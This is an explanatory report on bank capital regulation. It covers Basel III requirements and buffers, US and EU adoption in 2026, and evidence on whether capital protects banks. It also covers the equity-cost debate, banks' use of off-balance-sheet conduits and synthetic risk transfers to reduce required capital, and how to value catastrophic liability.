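Today's standard has three layers. *Common Equity Tier 1* (CET1) is essentially ordinary shares and retained profits, after deductions for items such as goodwill that are worth little in a failure. *Additional Tier 1* consists mainly of bonds with no maturity date, on which the bank can skip interest and which lose their value or turn into shares if the bank gets into serious trouble. *Tier 2* is chiefly subordinated debt. The Basel Committee sets these minimums in its current Framework, along with a *capital conservation buffer* of 2.5% made up entirely of CET1:

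| Share of risk-weighted assets | Minimum | Minimum plus buffer |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| Tier 1 (CET1 and Additional Tier 1) | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| Total capital (Tier 1 and Tier 2) | 8.0% | 10.5% |

The minimum capital requirement is still 8% of risk-weighted assets, as it was in 1988, but the capital must now be of higher quality. For a $100 business loan with a 100% risk weight, a bank must hold at least $4.50 of CET1, or $7 to keep its capital conservation buffer full. Supervisors can add another buffer when credit is growing too fast, and the largest international banks must hold additional capital.

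All these ratios apply to a whole banking group, since a parent and its subsidiary could otherwise both count the same money. National rules differ on which companies belong to the group. Canada's supervisor, OSFI (2023), includes every subsidiary except insurers.

Basel III also sets a minimum *leverage ratio*, which does not use risk weights. A bank must hold Tier 1 capital equal to at least 3% of its total exposure, which includes its assets and many of its off-balance-sheet commitments. A $100 government bond with a zero risk weight adds nothing to the bank's risk-weighted capital requirement but adds $3 to its leverage requirement. US federal regulations, published in the eCFR, set a general leverage ratio of 4% and apply the 3% version to larger banks as a supplement.

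The leverage ratio is a backstop in case the risk weights are wrong. But when it sets a higher requirement than the risk-weighted rules, a bank can swap safe assets for risky ones without needing more capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* notes that this is happening more often, and that some critics complain it breaks the link between capital and risk.

### Adoption in late 2026

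Nine years after the 2017 agreement, neither the United States nor the European Union applies all of it.

American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements by up to 20%, according to Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2 December 2026). Banks lobbied hard against it. In March 2026 the agencies replaced it with proposals that would lower required CET1 by up to 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for regional banks and 7.8% for community banks, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. These are percentages of the existing requirement, so with the full 4.8% cut, a bank that must now hold $100 billion of CET1 would need about $95.2 billion.

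In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that the proposals would remove overlapping requirements and match capital to actual risk. Large banks would stop using their own models for credit risk. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* explains that home loans, which the United States still weights at a flat 50%, would instead get a weight that rises with the size of the loan relative to the home's value. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected final rules before the end of the year.

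The Federal Reserve (2026) said the package brings the United States closer to meeting its commitment under the 2017 agreement. But the package omits the output floor, and Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, reported that this leaves the EU with difficult decisions about its own floor.

The EU has applied Basel III since January 2025, except for the new rules on trading losses, which it has held back, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted a temporary regime to run from 2027 to the end of 2029 unless EU governments or the European Parliament vetoed it within six months. Reuters reported in *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* that the Commission first wanted to see what the United States and Britain would do. The Commission was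 still settling its final reforms in early December, according to Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

The United States has used the same international Basel text to support one plan to raise capital requirements and another to cut them. Europe has delayed its rules because it fears being at a disadvantage to competitors that delay theirs. Regulators of any industry that can move its business abroad should expect similar pressure.

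### What happens as a bank nears the minimum

A bank may use its buffer, but while it does so it must keep more of its profits. The Basel Framework's chapter on buffers sets the following scale for a bank subject only to the 2.5% buffer:

| CET1 ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | No restriction |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 40% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 60% |
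| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

Suppose a bank with $1 billion of risk-weighted assets has $60 million of CET1, a ratio of 6%. If it earns $10 million, it must keep $6 million and may pay out the other $4 million in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. If it instead lost $10 million, its ratio would fall to 5% and it could pay out nothing. These figures assume that the bank has enough other capital instruments to meet its Tier 1 and total capital minimums, because any CET1 it needs for those minimums does not count towards the buffer.

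Supervisors intervene when a bank's capital falls below the minimum. Since 1991, American law has required *prompt corrective action*, a set of measures that grow harsher as capital falls. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its regulator restricts its growth. As the shortfall deepens, the regulator can order it to sell shares, replace managers or accept a merger. Once tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, the regulator must normally put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days. Congress wanted supervisors to act while some capital remained, because they had let insolvent savings institutions keep operating through the 1980s.

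The difference between a buffer and a minimum matters because a firm cannot spend money that it must hold at all times. The economist Charles Goodhart illustrated this with a traveller who reaches a railway station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because a local rule says that one taxi must always be waiting at the station. Similarly, a bank with CET1 of exactly 4.5% has capital that will protect creditors if it closes, but it cannot run that capital down to absorb a bad year and keep lending. To do that, it needs a buffer of capital above the 4.5% minimum.

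Banks have been reluctant to use their capital buffers. In 2020 regulators urged them to do so and keep lending through the pandemic. Using confidential American loan data, the economists Berrospide, Gupta and Seay found that banks that entered the pandemic with capital close to their buffer thresholds cut lending commitments to small and mid-sized firms by about 1.4% more per quarter than other banks did. Managers may fear that investors will see the dividend limits that come with using a buffer as a sign of distress. In practice, a usable buffer can therefore work much like a higher minimum requirement.

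### Whether capital keeps banks alive

Berger and Bouwman (2013), in *How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance During Financial Crises?*, examined almost every American commercial bank from 1984 to 2010, a period that included two banking crises, in the early 1990s and in 2007–09, and three crises that began in financial markets. They compared each bank's ratio of equity to total assets before a crisis with whether it was still in business afterwards. Small banks, with assets of up to $1 billion, were more likely to survive both crises and normal times if they had more capital. For medium and large banks, more capital helped mainly in the banking crises.

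Banks choose how much capital to hold, so cautious management might explain both a bank's high capital ratio and its survival. Berger and Bouwman tried to separate the effect of capital from that of caution with instrumental variables, a statistical method that looks for differences in capital with some outside cause. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Their result is still good evidence because it covers thousands of banks and more than one crisis.

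Bear Stearns, Washington Mutual, Lehman Brothers, Wachovia and Merrill Lynch all failed or sold themselves under pressure in 2008. Kuritzkes and Scott calculated in the *Financial Times* in 2009 that the five had reported capital ratios between 12.3% and 16.1% in their last quarterly disclosures, well above the 8% minimum. Washington Mutual's supervisor said the bank met the standard for a well-capitalised bank until the day it closed. By then, depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion in ten days.

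Part of the explanation is that American banks at that time booked a loan loss only when it was probable and they could estimate it, the same test that stops a chemical company from booking a loss for a future explosion. The banks' capital therefore looked intact while investors could already see that the loans were going bad. Accounting standards now make banks book expected losses sooner.

The risk weights also performed poorly. *The Dog and the Frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) compared the capital ratios of about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006. The banks that later failed had significantly lower leverage ratios than the survivors, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. This fits Berger and Bouwman's result, since they also measured equity against unweighted assets. Together, the findings suggest that capital did protect banks but that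 the official ratio measured it badly.

The same thing happened at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. At the end of 2022 it reported a CET1 ratio of about 12%, with roughly $16 billion of equity and $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The 2026 American proposals would make large regional banks include in their regulatory capital most unrealised gains and losses from *accumulated other comprehensive income*, chiefly those on bonds available for sale, according to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief*. This would not have covered most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses, which were on bonds it intended to hold to maturity.

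*Bank Capital Redux*, by Jordà, Richter, Schularick and Taylor, uses data from 17 advanced economies since 1870. It found that better-capitalised banking systems had not suffered fewer crises, but that their economies recovered faster when a crisis came. Capital seems to be better at limiting the damage from a crisis than at warning of one. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office similarly reported that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund, because capital falls only after a bank is already in trouble.

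### Is equity expensive?

Admati and Hellwig (2013) argue in *The Bankers' New Clothes* that shareholders demand a higher return than lenders largely because the bank has borrowed so much. They are responding to bankers, who often cite that higher return as the reason capital is costly. Their argument builds on a 1958 theorem by Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller.

Suppose a bank has assets of $100 that earn $4.40 a year on average. It funds them with $5 of equity and $95 of debt at 4%. Lenders receive $3.80 and shareholders receive $0.60, a 12% return on their equity. If the assets lose 2% of their value, shareholders lose 40% of their money.

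If the bank instead funds itself with $10 of equity and $90 of debt, the same fall costs shareholders only 20%. Lenders receive $3.60 and shareholders receive $0.80, an 8% return, so the bank's total cost of funds is still $4.40. Shareholders bear half as much risk as before and earn half as much extra return over debt. If they still demanded 12%, as the banker assumes, the cost would rise to $4.80.

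The theorem leaves out taxes and government guarantees, which both make debt cheaper. A bank that replaces $5 of debt with equity loses a tax deduction on $0.20 of interest, worth about 4 cents at a 21% tax rate. Admati and Hellwig accept that this is a cost to the bank but deny that it is a cost to society, because taxpayers gain what the bank loses. They make the same argument about the subsidy banks receive because creditors hope for a rescue. They would set the requirement at 20% to 30% of total assets, without risk weights.

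DeAngelo and Stulz (2015) object that the theorem misdescribes what a bank sells. People accept a low return on deposits because they can withdraw them at any time, so a bank provides something valuable by taking deposits. They argue that high leverage can therefore be efficient even without a tax advantage or guarantee. The argument is strong for deposits but weaker for long-term bonds, which a bank could replace with shares without turning away depositors. It also depends on deposits staying safe, which is harder to ensure when a bank has little capital.

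A second, empirical objection comes from Baker and Wurgler (2015), who confirmed that the shares of better-capitalised American banks were less risky but found that investors had not accepted lower returns on them over forty years. They estimated that raising the Tier 1 requirement by ten percentage points could double banks' average risk premium over Treasury bills. Kashyap, Stein and Hanson (2010) estimated that a ten-point rise in requirements would increase loan rates by only 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points in the long run, though they worried that even this small increase might push lending to unregulated firms.

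Raising a capital requirement can also do more economic harm than keeping it high. Gropp and colleagues found that when the European Banking Authority ordered large banks to raise their capital ratios in 2011, the banks did so mostly by cutting lending rather than issuing shares. A regulator can prevent this by requiring a dollar amount of new capital instead of a ratio, or by stopping dividends until the bank complies.

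Admati and Hellwig make the stronger argument about long-run social cost, at least for increases of a few percentage points in required capital. Their critics are right that the private cost is real, and firms avoid requirements because of it.

### How a bank differs from a firm facing liability

A bank's main losses come from its assets, and it can lose no more than $100 on a $100 loan. Liability for an accident has no such limit and no fixed relation to anything the firm owns. Under the 1988 weights, the hypothetical chemical company would need $68 million of capital, with its $850 million of plant and other assets weighted at 100% and its $150 million of cash and government securities at zero. It has $250 million, so it would easily meet the requirement, even though an explosion would cost it $2 billion. The requirement would be the same if the plant made something less dangerous, such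 as paint. A requirement for such a firm has to be based on the harm its activity could do. Basel's separate charge for operational losses, which include losses from lawsuits, is a closer model than the risk weights.

Losses also fall on different people at a bank than at a chemical plant. A bank's shareholders lose first and its bondholders next. Insured depositors do not monitor the bank, but an insurance fund pays them and a supervisor monitors the bank on the fund's behalf. The plant's neighbours usually have no such fund, so the case for requiring capital is at least as strong for the plant. DeAngelo and Stulz's defence of borrowing does not apply to the plant either, because nobody uses a chemical company's bonds as money.

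Loans go bad every year, so banks and supervisors have long records from which to set risk weights, although those records misled them about American home loans before 2008. A firm that could cause an unprecedented disaster has no comparable record. Bank losses also usually build up gradually, which gives dividend limits and corrective action time to work. A chemical company can go from full compliance to insolvency within a day, so its regulator needs the money in place beforehand and cannot count on rebuilding it as trouble approaches.

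The chemical company is much less exposed to runs than a bank. Depositors can withdraw their money in a day, and a rumour can bring down even a solvent bank, so banks need cash as well as capital. Accident victims have to wait for a settlement or a judgment, often for years. The company therefore needs less cash on hand, but its owners have time to take money out before the victims can collect. For that reason, the automatic limit on dividends is worth copying, and the company's regulator should make it start when the accident happens, not when the accounts show a loss.

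Bank supervisors can ask for a list of every loan, check the collateral and compare the bank with hundreds of others, but they still missed or tolerated the weaknesses of Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank. Liability for a future explosion isn't on any list, and accounting rules keep it off the balance sheet. To find it, a supervisor would need engineers to inspect the plant as well as accountants to read its books.

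## How banks avoided the rules through off-balance-sheet vehicles

By the summer of 2007, about $1.3 trillion of assets sat in vehicles called *conduits*. Banks had guaranteed most of them while holding very little capital against the guarantees. The banks had complied with the capital rules throughout, but they bore most of the losses when the assets lost value. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, worked out who set up the conduits and who paid when they failed.

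### How a conduit worked

A conduit was a separate company whose only business was to hold financial assets. Its sponsor, usually a large bank, set it up and managed it.

1. The conduit bought assets such as mortgages, customers' unpaid bills and securities backed by loans. These typically had three to five years to run.
2. It paid for them by selling *commercial paper*, a short-term IOU, mostly with a maturity of 30 days or less. The main buyers were money market funds, which invest in safe short-term debt.
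3. When the paper fell due, the conduit sold new paper to repay the old, and it kept doing so for as long as it held the assets.
4. The sponsor promised to pay if the conduit could not sell new paper. In return it charged a fee or kept the conduit's profits.

Money market funds could legally buy only highly rated paper, and a conduit that financed five-year assets with one-month debt could not have earned that rating without its sponsor's promise. Because it funded long-term assets with short-term debt, as banks do, a conduit was in effect a bank with almost no capital of its own.

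### How a liquidity guarantee covered credit losses

American regulators distinguished between two kinds of guarantee. A *credit guarantee* required the sponsor to repay the paper whatever happened to the assets, so the sponsor needed as much capital as if it owned them. A *liquidity guarantee* required the sponsor to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators saw this as cover for a temporary shortage of cash, and until 2004 they required no capital for it if it ran for a year or less.

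The outcome then depended on how the contract defined default. For rated assets, most sponsors defined it as a downgrade from investment grade to speculative grade, which marks riskier debt. For unrated assets, they defined it as a rise in late payments above a set level. Both measures usually move slowly, while half of the outstanding paper was due within 28 days.

Suppose a conduit holds $100 million of mortgages, financed with commercial paper due in three weeks. House prices fall and the mortgages are now worth $90 million, but few borrowers have missed a payment. The money market funds that hold the paper refuse to buy more when it comes due. Since the mortgages are not in default under the contract, the bank must buy them for the full $100 million, which repays the funds. Three months later, late payments pass the level at which the guarantee would have stopped applying, but the bank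 already owns the mortgages. It therefore bears a $10 million loss caused by borrowers' financial trouble, a risk the guarantee was supposed to exclude.

### The saving on $10 billion of assets

Suppose a bank wants to finance $10 billion of business loans, which have a risk weight of 100%. The last row of the table applies the rule that American regulators adopted in 2004, which counted 10% of a short-term liquidity guarantee as a loan.

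| How the bank holds the loans | Amount counted | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | $10 billion | $800 million |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $10 billion | $800 million |
| In a conduit with a short-term liquidity guarantee, before 2004 | $0 | $0 |
| In a conduit with a short-term liquidity guarantee, under the 2004 rule | $1 billion | $80 million |

Sponsors typically added a small credit guarantee covering 5% to 10% of the assets. If the guarantee covered 10%, the bank would need $80 million in capital for that part and $72 million for the liquidity guarantee on the rest. The total of $152 million is still less than a fifth of $800 million.

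To estimate what this saving was worth, Acharya and colleagues assumed that equity costs a bank five percentage points a year more than short-term debt, so $800 million of capital costs an extra $40 million a year. Disclosures by Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon suggest that conduits earned about 0.1% of their assets, or $10 million a year on $10 billion. The bank would therefore lose $30 million a year if it held full capital, but would make a $6 million profit if it held $80 million, because the extra cost would be only $4 million.

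### From Enron to the 2004 rule

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding debts in vehicles that resembled conduits. The Financial Accounting Standards Board responded by reviewing when a company must include such a vehicle in its accounts. In January 2003 it issued Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46), which required a company to consolidate a vehicle if the company held most of the risks or rewards, even if it owned none of the shares. After several large banks asked for guidance, the Board issued a revised version, FIN 46R, in December 2003. The revision required banks to bring many conduits onto their balance sheets, which would have lowered their capital ratios.

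Bank regulators acted to prevent this. In October 2003 they temporarily let banks exclude consolidated conduit assets from their risk-weighted assets, and proposed counting 20% of short-term liquidity guarantees in that calculation. The final rule in July 2004, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS), made the exclusion permanent and cut the 20% to 10%.

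The regulators had received 13 comment letters. Seven objected that 20% was too high, mostly citing low past losses on such guarantees, and six of those suggested 5% to 10%. One warned that American banks would lose business to foreign ones. The regulators generally agreed. They also allowed liquidity guarantees to pay for assets less than 90 days overdue, instead of less than 60.

The regulators knew that the guarantees exposed banks to credit risk. When they explained the rule, they noted that a conduit could make its bank buy assets at the first sign of trouble. But they based the charge on past losses and on the capital that banks themselves chose to hold, and no run on conduits had yet tested either figure.

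The regulators refused a commenter's request to leave conduit assets out of the leverage ratio too, because that ratio is meant to be a simple check based on the accounts. Banks found a way around this by selling *expected loss notes*, whose buyers agreed to bear the losses that a conduit would suffer on average. Under FIN 46R, the bank then no longer had to consolidate the conduit. Since past default rates were very low, the notes could be tiny. One industry group estimated them at 0.1% of conduit assets, or $10 million for a conduit of $10 billion. The bank kept the risk of worse-than-average losses, which capital is meant to cover. Citibank restructured two large conduits this way, leaving less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

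The volume of conduit paper stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing again in late 2004. Between September 2004 and July 2007, the paper that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion to $900 billion. The housing boom could explain some of that growth, but the 2004 rule probably contributed too. Mortgage lenders and specialist finance firms, which were not subject to bank capital rules in the same way, also sponsored conduits and did not increase their use of liquidity guarantees after 2004.

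Most European bank regulators also continued to ignore conduit assets when they calculated required capital, even after banks adopted international accounting standards and had to consolidate their conduits. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

### Which banks sponsored conduits

Acharya and colleagues used Moody's rating reports on 938 conduits between 2001 and 2009, records of individual sales of commercial paper, and the accounts of large American and European banks. In January 2007, 301 conduits had $1,236 billion of commercial paper outstanding, and conduits sponsored by commercial banks accounted for 74% of it.

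| Type of guarantee | Conduits | Paper, January 2007 ($ billion) | Share of paper | Paper defaulting by end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | 163 | 753 | 61% | 0% |
| Credit | 55 | 160 | 13% | 0% |
| Extendible notes | 55 | 231 | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | 28 | 93 | 7% | 16.6% |
| **All** | **301** | **1,236** | **100%** | **2.5%** |

The default rates are measured as a share of the paper outstanding in July 2007. With *extendible notes*, the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days. Investors had weaker protection because the assets could meet the contract's definition of default during the delay.

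Some banks had guaranteed more than they could afford to lose. Citigroup's conduits had $92.7 billion of commercial paper outstanding, while the bank had $90.9 billion of Tier 1 capital. ABN Amro's conduits had $68.6 billion, more than twice the bank's Tier 1 capital. Sachsen Landesbank, a German public-sector bank, had $1.3 billion of capital and sponsored conduits with $12.5 billion of paper.

If banks used conduits to save capital, those with the least equity should have used them most. The study tested this on 126 banks with more than $50 billion in assets, using accounts from 2000 to 2006. It compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between banks. When a bank's ratio of equity to total assets was 2.6 percentage points higher, its liquidity-guaranteed paper was lower by about 10% of its equity, a large difference given that the average was 25% of equity.

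Two further results support the explanation. Banks with less equity did not sponsor more conduits with credit guarantees, which exposed them to almost the same risks but saved no capital. Conduit sponsorship also had only a weak, statistically insignificant link with the official Tier 1 ratio. This would be expected if conduits kept that ratio up, because a bank short of equity could still report a healthy figure.

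The evidence is observational, and arithmetic may explain some of the link between conduit exposure and equity ratios. European banks that adopted international accounting standards had to include conduit assets in their total assets, which by itself lowers the ratio of equity to assets. The study also compared changes in conduit exposure with changes in the equity ratio a year earlier. The effect was smaller but still statistically significant, so arithmetic probably does not explain all of it.

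### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities because it could no longer value them. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate conduits paid on overnight paper and the Federal Reserve's policy rate jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Investors stopped buying new paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

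Almost all investors got their money back. By the end of 2008, only 2.5% of the paper had defaulted, none of it covered by a liquidity or credit guarantee. That figure may be too high, because the study counted a conduit as having defaulted unless it found a statement that investors had been repaid.

Sponsors did not publish most of their losses, so the study assumed that conduit assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. On that assumption, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, of which commercial banks bore about $52 billion to $154 billion. Outside investors lost at most about $5 billion. The range is rough, but State Street's published loss implies a higher rate, about 23%, on its own conduits. Stock prices also indicate that the banks were exposed. In the three days around 9 August, a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity lost 1.1 percentage points more of its market value than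 a similar bank with no conduits.

Sachsen Landesbank could not honour its guarantees and needed a bailout on 17 August. An 8% capital charge on its conduits would have required about $1 billion, or four-fifths of its total capital. At a 15% loss rate, that amount would have covered only about half of the losses.

### Structured investment vehicles

A *structured investment vehicle* (SIV) also bought long-term assets and sold commercial paper, but it raised much of its money from longer-term notes that the sponsor did not guarantee. In July 2007, SIVs had about $400 billion of these notes outstanding. The noteholders were supposed to bear losses, so an SIV transferred more risk away from the bank than a conduit with a liquidity guarantee did.

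Some banks rescued SIVs that they had no contractual duty to support. In December 2007 Citigroup announced that it would take on $49 billion of assets from seven such SIVs. If a sponsor lets its vehicle fail, investors may avoid its other products, and the damage to its reputation can cost more than a rescue. Bank supervisors call the risk that a bank will provide support it doesn't owe *step-in risk*. A capital rule based only on contracts doesn't cover this risk, even if it requires full capital against every written guarantee.

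### Repairs after the crisis

American regulators ended the 2004 exclusion in 2010, when new accounting rules forced banks to consolidate their conduits. According to the Basel Committee's *Step-in risk* (2026), a bank that gives a vehicle full credit or liquidity support must now consolidate it in most cases. International capital rules also count liquidity guarantees to conduits and SIVs at 100%, so a guarantee on $10 billion of business loans requires $800 million of capital again. If the whole $10 billion also counted as exposure under the Basel III leverage ratio, the bank would need at least $300 million of Tier 1 capital regardless of the risk weights.

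Step-in risk was harder to deal with because there is no contract to charge for. The Committee's guidelines set out six steps.

1. The bank lists the entities outside its regulatory group that it sponsors, invests in or has some other exposure to.
2. It removes those too small to matter and those that the law forbids it to rescue.
3. It checks the rest for signs that it would come under pressure to help. An entity might use the bank's name or finance long-term assets with short-term debt, or its investors might accept a return too low for the risk because they expect a rescue.
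4. It estimates how much capital and cash a rescue would take, and chooses a response.
5. It reports the results to its supervisor.
6. The supervisor reviews the assessment and decides whether to demand more.

The guidelines do not impose an automatic capital charge. A bank that finds a serious risk may treat the entity as part of its group or hold capital against a share of the possible support, but it may instead rely on an internal limit or disclosure. BIS's *Step-in risk* (2021) explains that supervisors can impose a punitive charge if a bank does carry out a rescue. The threat of a charge may deter some rescues, but the charge takes effect after the bank has spent the money.

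The Committee first considered automatic charges but dropped them after consulting the industry. Banks still objected to the remaining proposals. The Institute of International Finance (2017), a bank trade association, wrote with four other groups that existing rules already covered the problem. Since 2006, those rules had required a bank that supported a securitisation beyond its contractual duty to hold capital as if it still owned all the assets. The groups argued that new assessments would be burdensome and would in most cases "yield a null set". They also warned that banks might hesitate to support clients in difficulty for fear of appearing to rescue them to protect their own reputations.

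The objection is reasonable for conduits and SIVs, which other rules now cover, but weaker for new kinds of vehicle, because regulators had no special rule for SIVs before 2007 either. The associations wanted the guidelines postponed, but the Committee issued them in October 2017 and expected members to apply them by 2020. The guidelines' main weakness is that each bank makes the first judgement about its own vehicles. The bank also sets the threshold below which an entity is too small to matter, although its supervisor can challenge both decisions.

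### Newer routes: synthetic risk transfers

In a *synthetic risk transfer* (SRT), a bank keeps its loans and pays investors to bear part of the losses. The Basel Committee's *Synthetic risk transfers* (2026) gives an example with €2 billion of loans at an average risk weight of 55%. The bank must hold capital equal to 8% of risk-weighted assets, which is €88 million. The bank bears the first €20 million of losses. Investors bear the next €160 million and provide that amount in advance as cash or collateral. The bank bears any losses beyond that.

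The bank needs €20 million of capital for the first slice and none for the slice that the investors cover. The top slice of €1,820 million has a risk weight of 15% and requires €21.8 million. Total required capital falls to €41.8 million, less than half the original amount.

Unlike a conduit's liquidity guarantee, an SRT moves losses to outside investors. If the loans lose €100 million, the bank pays €20 million and the investors pay €80 million. A bank that had put the same loans in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee would probably have paid the whole €100 million.

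*The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026), an article in the BIS Quarterly Review, estimates that SRTs protected almost €800 billion of loans at the end of 2024, and that annual issuance had increased fivefold since 2016. The average issuing bank raised its CET1 ratio by about 0.43 percentage points. That is small compared with average ratios of 14% to 16%, though a few banks gained more than one percentage point. According to Mondaq's *Basel Committee Publishes Report On Synthetic Risk Transfer Markets*, there is generally no limit on the total capital relief a bank can get, apart from some exceptions in the United States.

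As with conduits, banks with less capital are more likely to use SRTs, but the measured effect is small. A typical EU bank is only 0.25 percentage points more likely to issue an SRT if its CET1 ratio is one percentage point lower. This may understate the link, because issuing an SRT raises the CET1 ratio, just as conduits propped up the Tier 1 ratio.

The protection can also run out when the bank needs it. An SRT usually lasts three to five years, after which the bank must find investors for a new one to keep lending at the same level. If it cannot find them in a recession, it has to cut lending or let its capital ratio fall. Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues (2025) also warn in the IMF working paper *Recycling Risk* that investors are using more borrowed money and that competition among them may weaken lending standards. Both papers describe the dangers as limited for now.

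Some of the borrowed money comes from banks. Suppose a fund borrows €110 million from a second bank to help provide the €160 million of collateral in the example, and pledges its investment as security. If losses wipe out the investment and the fund fails, the second bank could lose the €110 million. The first bank has still shed the risk, but much of it stays in the banking system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, says such lending undermines SRTs, according to *FSB warns of ‘circles of risks’ in bank risk transfer deals*. The Basel Committee found no data on the scale of this lending.

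### Loans to private credit funds

Private credit funds lend investors' money directly to companies, typically mid-sized ones. The market was worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Private Credit* (2026), and has not yet been through a long downturn. Banks compete with these funds but also lend to them, and lending to a fund can require much less capital than lending directly to the companies it finances.

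A bank saves capital when it lends to a vehicle that holds the fund's loans as collateral. Suppose the vehicle owns $100 million of business loans and borrows $70 million from the bank. The fund's investors bear the first $30 million of losses, so capital rules can treat the bank's loan like the senior slice of a securitisation. The loan's risk weight can be as low as 20%, in which case the bank needs $1.12 million of capital. If it lent the $70 million directly to the companies at a 100% weight, it would need $5.6 million. PYMNTS's *Private Credit Sector Could Benefit From New Bank Capital Rules* (2026) reports that the American proposals of March 2026 would lower the 20% weight to 15%. The bank in this example would then need $840,000.

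A lower requirement is justified if the $30 million cushion is real, because the bank is then safer than a direct lender. But the bank's safety depends on how the fund values its loans, which outsiders can't easily check. The FSB has reported rising defaults and poor transparency, according to Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026).

Supervisors do not have a reliable total for this lending either. FSB members reported about $220 billion of credit lines to private credit funds, while commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion (The Asian Banker, *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across 2t private credit market*). European banks have disclosed €120 billion of private credit exposure, but gaps in their disclosures make comparison difficult (Walker, 2026, *European banks disclose €120bn of private credit exposure*).

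Experts interviewed for *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026) said the American proposals could make this business more attractive to banks. According to Mondaq, the proposals would also lower risk weights on some direct loans to companies, so banks might take business back from the funds, which makes the net effect hard to predict.

### Does minimum capital just move risk elsewhere?

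The conduits could mean that capital requirements mainly push risk to wherever the rules do not apply. A more hopeful explanation is that regulators wrote one bad exemption, and that few conduits would have existed without it.

Spain and Portugal are good evidence for the hopeful explanation, though two countries may have differed from the rest in other ways. The finding that banks short of equity did not turn to credit guarantees is also good evidence for it. Acharya and colleagues also conclude from their profit calculation that a full capital charge would probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits at all.

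That calculation assumes a risk weight of 100%, but many of the largest conduits held top-rated securities, which had a weight of only 20% in the United States. A full charge on $10 billion of these would have been $160 million, which would have cost the bank $8 million a year at the study's cost of equity. The conduit earned $10 million, so some American conduits might have stayed profitable without the exemption. But their sponsors would have held only $160 million against losses of $500 million, even at the study's lower loss rate of 5%. For these assets, the low risk weight contributed as much to the shortage of capital as the treatment of guarantees did.

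There was also more than one exemption. Short-term guarantees had carried no capital charge since 1988, and the 2004 rule raised the charge on them but cancelled the effect of the new accounting standard. Banks used expected loss notes to get around the leverage ratio, and most European regulators made their own exception for conduits. Many authorities made similar mistakes, often after banks had asked them to, so it is unwise to treat the mistakes as accidents. Any capital requirement gives firms a reason to lobby for exemptions and look for gaps.

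Even so, less risk escaped the rules than pessimists claim, and most of the required capital stayed in place. For the 30 largest sponsors, a full 8% charge on their conduits would have come to $69 billion, or about 6% of their Tier 1 capital. The gain from SRTs today is about 3% of the average issuer's CET1 ratio. These figures do not measure all avoidance, because banks had other ways to economise on capital. The damage was concentrated in banks such as Sachsen Landesbank, where one gap in the rules allowed enough risk to use up almost all the bank's capital.

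The evidence favours keeping a minimum and setting the capital requirement for each commitment according to who would pay in a disaster, however the commitment is labelled. Regulators should also be wary of exemptions justified by low past losses, especially for hazards that have never produced a large one. Conduits left the risk of loss with the banks, but a firm facing catastrophic liability may instead want a subsidiary it can abandon to the subsidiary's creditors, so its regulator would also have to make sure the parent bears the losses.

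## Estimating the size of a catastrophic liability

A disaster's *harm* is everything that people lose because of it. A firm's *liability* is the amount the law would make the firm pay. Shavell's models assume that courts award damages equal to the harm, but in practice the two amounts can differ by billions of dollars. Capital above the liability gives a firm no more reason to take care, because courts can't take the extra money. If an accident would do $4 billion of harm and the law limits damages to $500 million, a firm that raises its capital from $500 million to $4 billion still has only $500 million to lose in court.

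### Putting deaths, injuries and damage in money

Economists value deaths by asking what people will give up for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their chance of death by 1 in 100,000. The reduction would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay $14.2 million for it. That sum is the *value of a statistical life*. The figure comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department updates it for prices and incomes, and it rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. The department values injuries as fractions of a death. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) counts a serious injury as 10.5%, or about $1.49 million at the 2025 value.

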